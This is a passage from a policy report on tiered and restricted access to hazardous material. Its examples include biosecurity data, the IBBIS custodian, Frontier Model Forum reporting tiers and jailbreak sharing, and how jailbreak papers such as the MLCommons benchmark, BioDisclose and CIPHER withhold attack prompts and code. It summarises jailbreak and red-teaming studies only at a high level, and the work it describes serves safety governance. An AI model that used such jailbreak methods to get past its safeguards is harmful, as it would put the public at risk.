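The alliance's Passport standard, also approved in 2019, gives a cloud service proof that a committee, possibly in another country, has approved a researcher to use data the service holds. A Passport is a digital identity that carries signed statements called visas. Voisin and colleagues describe five types of visa.

| Visa | What it tells the service that holds the data |
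|---|---|
| Controlled access grants | A committee has approved this person for a particular dataset |
| Researcher status | This person is a genuine researcher or clinician |
| Affiliation and role | This person holds a certain position at a certain institution |
| Accepted terms and policies | This person has agreed to specified conditions |
| Linked identities | Two accounts belong to the same person |

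When the melanoma researcher signs in, software gathers her visas into a Passport and presents it to the cloud service. The service checks the visas' signatures and opens only the datasets they cover. Every visa has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it early if, for example, she moves to another university.

A Passport carries a committee's decision, but other committees don't have to agree with it. A researcher who needs data from five committees may still have to persuade all five, though she can reuse the proof of her identity and profession. AI developers that vet security firms could share proof of identity in the same way and still make their own decisions about access.

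### How long committees take and how they decide

Dementias Platform UK lets researchers request data from 42 long-running health studies in one place, though each study keeps its own committee. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* gives a target of 28 days for a committee's response. The median response time was 28 days, but the mean was 40, so some researchers waited far longer than the target. If a committee has not responded after 200 days, the platform treats the project as closed.

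Institutions were more willing to share a legal agreement than an application process. Of the 42 studies, 38 accepted the platform's standard legal agreement, but only 28 accepted its streamlined application process. The technical work was comparatively quick, and researchers typically had access within 24 hours of returning a completed agreement if the data was already on the platform.

Committees also differ in how they reach decisions. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 11% of committees let one member process a request, 52% used a small group and 37% required the full committee. For the final decision, 41% required unanimity, 41% required a majority and 15% left it to the chair.

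The voting rule alone could change many outcomes. If each member of a five-person committee independently had a 90% chance of approving a reasonable request, the request would succeed about 99% of the time under majority rule but only 59% of the time (0.9^5) under unanimity. Real members discuss requests and influence one another, so the gap is probably smaller, but the same request could still fare quite differently at two committees with different voting rules.

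*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes inconsistent and duplicate decisions as a growing concern. The survey shows that procedures vary but doesn't measure how often committees disagree about the same request. A better test would be to send identical requests to many committees and compare their answers.

Workload explains some of the delay. In the survey, 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month, and 71% of members said their job descriptions did not explicitly include committee work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months. Scientists have also complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or designed to block unpopular lines of research,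 and appeals are difficult or impossible.

### The IBBIS arrangement

Companies that make DNA for laboratories check each order for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the companies' software no longer recognised it.

The researchers warned the companies privately, following the practice of software security. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team grew to include people from industry and biosecurity organisations and worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test and patch their screening. Other companies learned of the problem and the patches in about July 2024. *Science* published the team's paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

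Wittmann said on the Microsoft Research Podcast that the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two, but that the team then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out how to release its findings. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave the team conflicting advice. When the team submitted a version without sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked to see some of them.

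The solution was to give the sensitive materials to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

Researchers applying to IBBIS state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, the organisation's technical lead, said on the podcast that the team had modelled the checks on those DNA companies already make on their customers. Most applicants should succeed if they have a reason to use the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or can explain why they don't. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that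 includes non-disclosure terms and varies with the data they want to see.

Alexanian described three tiers of material.

| Tier | Contents | How it could help a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them |
| More sensitive | The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught | Shows which ones escaped detection |
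| Most sensitive | The code for the whole process | Makes it easier to produce and test new ones |

The team sorted the materials by how much each would help someone who already had the public tools. As a result, the final version of the paper included a good deal of information that an early version, posted in December 2024, had left out.

Microsoft funded an endowment intended to pay for storage and vetting in perpetuity. An ordinary research grant would run out long before some of the materials became harmless. The terms allow IBBIS to declassify materials when the risk subsides, and they provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft did not give the size of the endowment in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would cover a sharp rise in applications.

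The same team used the arrangement again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They withheld their supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS. A second paper can therefore use an existing custodian without another two years of negotiation. Comparing the arrangement with the genomic committees would require knowing how many people have applied, how long they waited and how many IBBIS refused, but neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement reports these figures.

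IBBIS succeeded where the US government had failed in 2012 partly because its task was easier. The DNA companies already had their patches, so no health official urgently needed the withheld files. Microsoft could also pay for a custodian, and the team had time to negotiate with the journal.

### Biosecurity data levels

Two proposals from early 2026 would make restricted access a general system, one for the data used to train biological AI models and the other for the models themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about pathogens. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

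| Level | Data covered, in broad terms | Main condition | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
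| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the use | Secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced dangerous traits | Screening in advance | Secure environment with stricter identity checks |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computer system called a trusted research environment. They could take out results that had passed a check, but not the data. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying health records, already works this way. This avoids a weakness of ordinary gated access, which lets an approved user download a file and pass it on. If researchers trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, the system would also stop them from removing the model's weights.

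Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a trained committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal the committee's decision to a neutral body. The proposal includes these protections because of the complaints about NIH's committees. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

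The case for controlling data rests on early experiments. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training and found that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and its performance improved. This supports the idea that data matters, but it also shows how someone can undo the precaution when the model and the missing data are both public.

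The levels would not remove data that is already public. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that some experts also doubt that withholding pathogen data would do much, since design methods often draw on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. They present the levels as hypotheses to test and would revise them if models learned dangerous skills from data in the lower levels.

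### Managed access to biological AI models

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts models into four risk levels. It also distinguishes handing over a model from letting people use it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
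|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A host could start with the lightest check, which is confirming a user's institutional email address. If users also need a reason for access, the host could hold a video call or inspect a government ID, then look for publications or other signs of scientific work. If access is for a specific project, the host could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

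Hosted access gets lighter checks because the host keeps control of the model. A hosted model is less open than one with downloadable weights, but more people may be able to use it. Someone who downloads the weights needs a powerful computer and the skill to run the model, while a hosted version may need only a web browser.

The two proposals are compatible in principle, but one scale rates data and the other rates models. Training a model on BDL-3 data would not automatically put the model at risk level 3. IBBIS has its own three tiers, and AI companies have drafted separate tiers for the results of biology evaluations. A researcher approved under one scheme would have to explain that approval when applying under another, much as genomic researchers did before Passports.

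In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) sees a similar problem in ordinary biological data, which US institutions keep in separate systems that do not work together. NTI says it plans to define its risk tiers more precisely and build a demonstration platform with partners.

### Who gets left out

Carter and Butchello found that vetting for legitimacy tends to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An automated check for a university email address would reject a scientist at a small public health laboratory that uses a free email service. For this reason, one of their interviewees wanted a person to review the evidence, which would be fairer but slower.

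In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vouch for their own researchers, as banks verify their customers. Model hosts would then not have to investigate thousands of strangers. But institutions would gain power over who can do certain research, and independent scientists would need some other sponsor. IBBIS is willing to hear why an applicant has no institution, a sensible exception that other schemes could copy.

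Cost can exclude people whom a committee would approve. UK Biobank's *Tiered access* describes three tiers of health data with different charges, so a poorly funded team may have to settle for less data. Politics can also keep scientists away. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one said that scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear of losing funding because of their research interests.

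These exclusions can also reduce safety. In 2012 the H5N1 details were most useful to health officials in countries where the virus was circulating, some of whom might have struggled to satisfy a committee in Washington. Lifting restrictions during an outbreak, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would not help officials who need the data to detect the outbreak.

### Upkeep and the protection gained

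In *Disseminating biological AI models*, Gitter (2025) notes that a gated file needs staff for as long as anyone might request it, while a public file needs little attention after release. He points to existing services that could share this work, including Hugging Face, which lets developers approve who downloads a model. One small organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies, whose materials closely resemble those at IBBIS, expected every applicant to take up staff time and thought it might also have to pay legal fees for user agreements and export controls.

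Academic laboratories have particular trouble managing restricted access. When students and junior researchers leave, a laboratory may lose the person who knew how to vet applicants. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) observes, from its author's experience on promotion committees, that they have only recently begun to reward open-source software. Most would not regard a managed release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also require open data, so a scientist who restricts access may have fewer places to publish. A shared custodian with its own funding, like IBBIS, would relieve laboratories of most of this work, though journals would still have to accept the arrangement.

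Whether restricting access is worthwhile depends largely on what a rejected applicant can do next. Someone IBBIS refuses could try to recreate the redesigned sequences with public tools, so the arrangement delays and inconveniences people more than it stops them. That is still worthwhile for a light check that most researchers should pass. New data on dangerous viruses is much harder to recreate because producing it takes laboratories, money and expertise. Strict controls on such data would achieve more, provided the same data was not available from another country. Restricting a model's weights achieves little if its code and training data are public and the computing power to train it is affordable.

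Some materials may be too dangerous to share under any of these arrangements, since every approved user increases the chance of theft or a leak. Gitter's slides quote the view that researchers should anticipate such cases and avoid work whose harms outweigh its benefits. For the H5N1 papers, someone would have had to make that judgement before the experiments began.

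## The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers and sharing agreement

AI developers face the same kind of problem as biologists when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders need details of the test to judge it, but those details may also show people which model to misuse and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts these details into three release tiers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six companies have also agreed to share information about flaws and threats with one another.

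The tiers cover three kinds of evaluation: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions; red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model; and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes an uplift study in which novices attempt biological tasks in a real laboratory.

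### What each tier contains

Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. The Forum also wants evaluators to publish the human results, because a model's score of 60% means little unless readers know whether trained biologists scored 30% or 90%. For a benchmark, evaluators should include one example question, with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed.

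Tier 2, for trusted networks, contains the full threat model (a detailed account of who might cause harm and how), in-depth methods, and a detailed interpretation of the results. Experts need this material to check one another's reasoning, but a full threat model could also help someone cause that harm. For the gravest threats, the Forum would keep it mostly private.

Tier 3 is private and covers specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made the model better at biology tests, and private question sets. Only those who need this information to make a decision should have it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The Forum cites both the risk of misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding training data.

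Tier 1 matches the open tier, and Tier 3 matches the confidential one. Tier 2 resembles a gated tier, but the Forum does not say who approves people for access or on what conditions.

A weakness can move out of Tier 3 once the developer fixes it or after a set period. The Forum suggests 12 months, about four times Project Zero's deadline for software bugs. It also advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it. Under that advice, a finding about a model whose weights are public could stay unpublished indefinitely.

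### One evaluation with two outcomes

The Forum lists 18 types of information and marks eight of them as depending on the result. Footnotes add two more, the branch of biology and the description of participants.

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, tests an unreleased model on a public benchmark and a private set of virology questions. It also runs a trial in which 30 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and 30 others attempt them with only a search engine. In one outcome, the model scores far below specialists and both groups do equally badly. In the other, the model outscores specialists, the novices using it do much better than those using the search engine, and testers find a prompt that reliably defeats its safeguards.

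| Part of the report | No dangerous ability | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Public, in general terms |
| Branch of biology | Public | Public only as "biology", if naming virology would add risk |
| Score on the public benchmark | Public | Public |
| Example question | Public, with the virus's name removed | Trusted networks or private |
| Main finding from the other tests | Public scores and risk level | Public risk level only |
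| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks, with a public summary | Trusted networks or private |
| How Alder drew out the model's abilities | Trusted networks, with the hours spent made public | Trusted networks or private |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Mostly private if the threat is grave |
| Prompt that defeats the safeguards | None found | Private until fixed |
| Private question set | Private | Private |

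The last column involves some judgement because the Forum's advice is general and sometimes conflicts. The Forum recommends publishing results on public benchmarks in full, but it also accepts that researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level once a model crosses a danger threshold. The table follows the benchmark advice, which is more specific, partly because anyone with access to the model could run a public benchmark.

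The Forum's advice on naming models is harder to reconcile. It recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. Elsewhere it advises against naming a model if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both pieces of advice would apply to a public model with such a weakness, and evaluators would have to choose between them.

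### Elicitation and claims of inability

Evaluators often improve a model's performance before measuring it, for example by training it further or giving it tools. This is called elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or a general principle, such as whether the model could use tools.

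Publishing evaluation methods helps readers interpret scores, which depend heavily on the method used. If Alder asks each question once and reports 40%, while another team lets the same model search the internet and reports 70%, readers need to know both methods to see that the results may be consistent. But a published technique that helps evaluators may also help attackers.

Some experts wanted developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the Forum, this is because such a model is less hazardous and because outsiders need to be able to check a claim that supports a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough).

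The asymmetry is reasonable because the two kinds of result need different evidence. One well-documented success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not get it to succeed. Even if none of the 30 novices using the model completed a task, the true success rate could be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The asymmetry is also reasonable because a false claim of danger may delay a useful product, whereas a false claim of inability may lead to a dangerous model being sold.

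Elicitation methods are most useful to outsiders when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Publishing them is also usually least risky then, although a method that fails on one model may work on its successor. A sensible rule would be to publish the methods behind every such claim and withhold only the steps that reviewers expect to make a stronger model dangerous.

### What readers can infer from an omission

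If developers publish more after reassuring results, leaving something out suggests a dangerous result. Suppose 10 of 100 evaluations find a dangerous ability, and developers omit the example question from nine of those 10 reports and from nine of the 90 harmless ones. A reader who sees no example question can then infer a 50% chance that the evaluation found a dangerous ability, up from 10%.

This matters mainly for details, because the Forum recommends publishing the overall risk level anyway. If Alder reports on four branches of biology but gives examples for only three, it draws attention to the fourth. A university that tests five companies' models and names only four of the companies has a similar problem.

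Developers could avoid much of this by deciding before the test what they will publish and using the same template whatever the result. This would keep some harmless details private, but it would also make it harder to use an information hazard as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing score, which is fairly easy under the Forum's result-dependent tiers.

### Use of the tiers since 2025

The Forum called the tiers preliminary and expected to refine them. In September 2026, its *Publications* still listed only the March 2025 version. The Forum does not ask developers to state which tier withheld information falls under, so readers can't tell whether a gap in a report on a new model reflects the Forum's advice.

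Two datasets from projects financed by the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, are examples of similar decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. It is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The other dataset has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and its developers were withholding it pending a review of its information hazards. The virology test is the more encouraging precedent for universities because academics can obtain it without working for a member company.

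### The information-sharing agreement

The tiers recommend what to share but do not provide a way to share it. For the six member companies, the Forum's agreement does. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that all the members had signed it by 28 March 2025. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data
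- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as skills relevant to biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If OpenAI sent Google a jailbreak, for example, Google could test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but could not use it to improve an unrelated product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

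Most of the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not publish how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or which flaws they fixed as a result.

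A little outside evidence comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites unnamed people who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. This suggests that the channel works when the companies face a common threat. But copying also threatens their revenue, so this is weaker evidence that a company would tell its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

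A channel for sharing findings does not settle disagreements about their severity. Amazon and Anthropic were both parties to the agreement in June 2026, when Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 led to the export order. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It would grade the capability gained, the scope of the jailbreak and how easily someone could deploy it. These criteria resemble three of the four axes in the draft that Anthropic published in July.

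### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum presented its approach at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish three activities that people often confuse. The last row of the table applies them to Alder.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
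| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Example | Alder warns other developers about a new kind of jailbreak | Alder tells a regulator that the jailbreak has caused serious harm | Alder suspends the attackers' accounts and blocks the method |

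The Forum handles the first of these and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. The concern is fair, but the companies that fund the Forum would also benefit from less regulatory oversight. Legislators could address the concern by making the event itself trigger the duty. Alder would then have to report serious harm whether or not it had discussed the jailbreak with its rivals, and discussing it would not create a new duty.

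The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many minor reports could hide the important ones. But its own exchange is open only to members, so a regulator would learn of a near miss only if a company chose to mention it. The proposed SAFE exchange would require its members to report some near misses, though not to regulators.

The Forum also warns that a short deadline can produce an unreliable report if the company has to explain the cause before investigating it. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would solve most of this problem. The Forum adds that a duty to report does not provide the staff to respond. This applies to voluntary sharing too, since a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks still needs engineers to test them.

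### Who counts as trusted

The Forum's examples of trusted parties for Tier 2 are government agencies, "trusted members of the research community", other AI developers, important suppliers and third parties that help with sharing. The Forum does not say how a researcher becomes trusted, who decides or how to appeal the decision. A biologist who knows someone at Anthropic may get the details of an evaluation, while an equally qualified biologist in another country may not know whom to ask. IBBIS, by contrast, accepts applications for its restricted biological materials and gives reasons when it refuses.

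The Forum also suggests that evaluators could use it as a trusted network for sharing private question sets. This would favour its members, since universities cannot realistically join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires evidence that a company can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, a record of safety work, and a promise of at least three years of financial support.

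The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Another AI company could therefore qualify while several months behind the leaders, if it met the other conditions.

The Forum's membership leaves large gaps. Of the seven companies CERT/CC warned about the two jailbreaks in 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum, while DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X do not. A flaw common to all seven would still need a coordinator outside the Forum. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on the expansion. University researchers can join its expert discussions and apply for grants, but they are not part of the exchange.

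Opening the exchange to academics would make leaks more likely, and companies may be less frank with people who are free to publish. A university group could instead receive only the reports relevant to its work, under the same limits on use. That would be much safer than full access and would let someone without a competing product check whether a fix worked.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. This would probably be faster, because trusted relationships take time to build, but it would also preserve the current membership unless the Forum expanded first. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law. More than a year after signing the agreement, the members were apparently still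 unsure what the law allowed them to share.

### Whether outsiders can check

The full text of the agreement is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, notes that this makes it unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The Forum's public descriptions do not mention an auditor, a penalty or a deadline for sharing, so a member could keep a serious jailbreak to itself for months without breaking any published rule.

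The Forum's structure doesn't provide an independent check either, since its member companies fund it through fees and its board consists of one representative from each. The companies' own safety rules also sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and do not always make clear who has the authority to decide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

A stronger industry body may follow. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies plan an authority modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency oversees it. An AI authority with those powers but no government oversight could enforce a sharing agreement, but the public would still have to trust the companies that ran it.

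The Forum could make its agreement easier to check without revealing any jailbreaks. Each year it could publish the number of reports shared in each category, the median time between discovering a flaw and warning other members, and the share of warnings that led to a fix. An outside auditor with access to the reports could confirm the figures. For the biology tiers, the auditor could compare a sample of full evaluations with the published versions and state whether each omission had a safety reason.

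## Release tiers in AI papers and proposals for conferences

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its tiers for tests that AI companies mostly run on their own models. Researchers who publish papers have no agreed tiers, so a team that wants to withhold something writes its own rules, usually in an ethics section or an appendix. Two proposals from 2026 would replace these with common rules.

### Four papers with their own tiers

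In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with public weights on behalf of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent the models 264 prompts on harmful subjects, first undisguised and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11% to almost 19%. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested five models with 480 requests for dangerous biomedical information, made under a pretext such as writing a dissertation.

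The other two papers are about attacks. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes 41 ways language-model systems can go wrong, often because one component accepts text from another without checking it. *CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that reads papers about jailbreaking image generators and writes working attack code from them.

| Paper | Open | Restricted or withheld | Who may ask | Who decides |
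|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Each model's overall grade, pooled results by type of harm, scoring rules, error rates | Attack prompts and code, each model's results by type of harm | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | MLCommons |
| Schwarz | Method, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary results | Full transcripts | Peer reviewers, editors and the companies whose models failed | The author |
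| Sheng and colleagues (planned) | Core software, testing tools, sanitised settings | High-risk attack code | Verified academic researchers | Not named |
| Zhu and colleagues (planned) | Sanitised scenarios, redacted templates, grading code, overall results | Full high-risk prompts, replies with complete procedures | Applicants who give a purpose, an affiliation and a plan for handling the data | Not named |

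None of the four describes an outside body to rule on requests or hear appeals. An independent researcher who wants to repeat Schwarz's work has no advertised way to obtain the transcripts. MLCommons has let a member organisation review its attack code, which is useful but less independent than an outside audit. Zhu and colleagues' open tier is unclear because their release policy describes it as unrestricted, but their ethics statement requires users to accept terms before getting the data.

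BioDisclose sorts individual replies by how dangerous they are. By the paper's count, about 64% of the 2,400 replies refuse or stay general, and these can usually be released after a routine check. Another 34% contain technical details that may need redaction, and the 2% that contain complete procedures are left out of the open release. Most of the data can therefore be public, but this depends on accurate sorting. In a test sample, the automated grader missed about 9% of the replies that people judged to contain technical details or complete procedures.

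Maple and colleagues explain unusually clearly why they withheld material. They withheld attack prompts because the prompts could help misusers and developers could train on them, which would raise a model's score without making it safer. They withheld each model's results by type of harm mainly because the measurements were too rough. The benchmark has only 24 original prompts for each type of harm, and its automated grader still makes more errors than the team wants. If a model failed 3 of 24 prompts, its measured failure rate would be 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

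When something can be released depends on why it was withheld. Better measurement would allow MLCommons to publish the detailed results, and it expects to do so for child sexual exploitation because child-safety experts advised that organisations working on the problem would find them valuable. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. When MLCommons retires the benchmark, it could publish prompts it withheld only to stop developers training on them, but not prompts that still produce weapon instructions.

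CIPHER suggests that a release tier may offer limited protection if it withholds code but publishes a detailed description of the method. Its agents rebuilt 11 attacks on image generators, including four with no public code. They took an average of about 13 minutes per attack in the nine cases that Sheng and colleagues timed. The success rates for the four attacks without public code differed from the published ones by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the seven with code. The largest gap, 10.9 points, was for an attack whose developers had not released a specially trained model and its training data. This suggests that trained weights and data are harder to recreate than code, although the sample is small. The ten rebuilt attacks that the team tried on OpenAI's GPT-image-2, a well-defended product, each succeeded less than 3.5% of the time.

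### How a cryptographic commitment works

When a team withholds its data, outsiders may suspect that the version an auditor eventually sees is not the one behind the paper. Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment to rule this out. Such commitments commonly use a hash, like the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of software bugs:

1. The researcher packs the transcripts into one file and adds a long random number.
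2. A hash function turns the file into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters.
3. The researcher publishes the code and keeps the file private.
4. An auditor who later receives the file runs the same function and compares the two codes.

Changing one letter of a transcript produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 code. If the codes match, the auditor has the file the researcher committed to. The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file contained only "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

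A commitment doesn't show that the data was honest or complete. A researcher could run 500 trials, delete the 100 most awkward ones and commit to the rest. Committing to the list of planned trials before running them would reveal the missing trials. Publishing the code also shows that the file existed by a certain date. Schwarz offers to give the code to reviewers and companies privately. They can confirm that they all received the same archive, but an auditor who arrives later would have to get the original code from one of them.

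### Badges and sharing rules at conferences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computer science conference papers, already awards badges that show how far others have checked a paper's artefacts. It last revised the rules for these badges in 2020.

| Badge | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the artefacts in a permanent public archive |
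| Artifacts Evaluated | Reviewers have examined the artefacts and found that they work, or that others could readily reuse them |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results using the authors' artefacts |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artefacts |

The badges are separate, so reviewers can evaluate an artefact that the public never sees. A team with a dangerous jailbreak could earn the "Evaluated" badge without the "Available" one. The badges reward authors who submit to a check, but a paper can make the same claims without any badges.

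USENIX Security, a leading security conference, introduced a stricter policy for its 2025 meeting. It expects authors to share their artefacts by default and, if they can't share some of them, to explain why in the paper. However, an explanation does not let anyone else examine the withheld artefacts.

### The NeurIPS proposal

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, limit what authors may conclude from evidence that nobody else can check. Their rules would apply to "frontier AI safety claims", such as a claim that a highly capable model is safe enough to release or has adequate safeguards. The rules would cover a benchmark score only if the authors used it to support such a claim.

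The rules would cover a model if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would also cover any paper that reported testing a model for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or copying itself, whatever the result. This would apply to models of any size, so developers could not escape the rules by training a small but dangerous model.

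Authors would submit a claim inventory that lists every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would name the artefacts needed to check it and the tier they want for those artefacts. They would also state the model version they tested, the test conditions, the safeguards and tools used, and what remains uncertain. Claims in the same paper could have different tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support | Label on the paper |
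|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Release adds no material risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions | Publicly Reproducible |
| 2, controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers and a public summary | Strong conclusions with stated limits | Confidentially Reviewed |
| 3, restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of the restriction | Background information only | Restricted Claim |

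Authors could still mention a Tier 3 result, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. NeurIPS would not accept a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result depended on Tier 3 evidence. The Forum's tiers, by contrast, classify information without limiting what a company may conclude from it.

A confidential panel of five to seven people would review Tier 2 evidence. Members would serve three-year terms and would mostly be academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. They could not review work by anyone they had written with in the past five years, or by an organisation that had funded them in the past two. They would read the material on a secure system without making copies, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim. Less hazardous material, such as a large set of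 ordinary test prompts, would need only one suitable reviewer.

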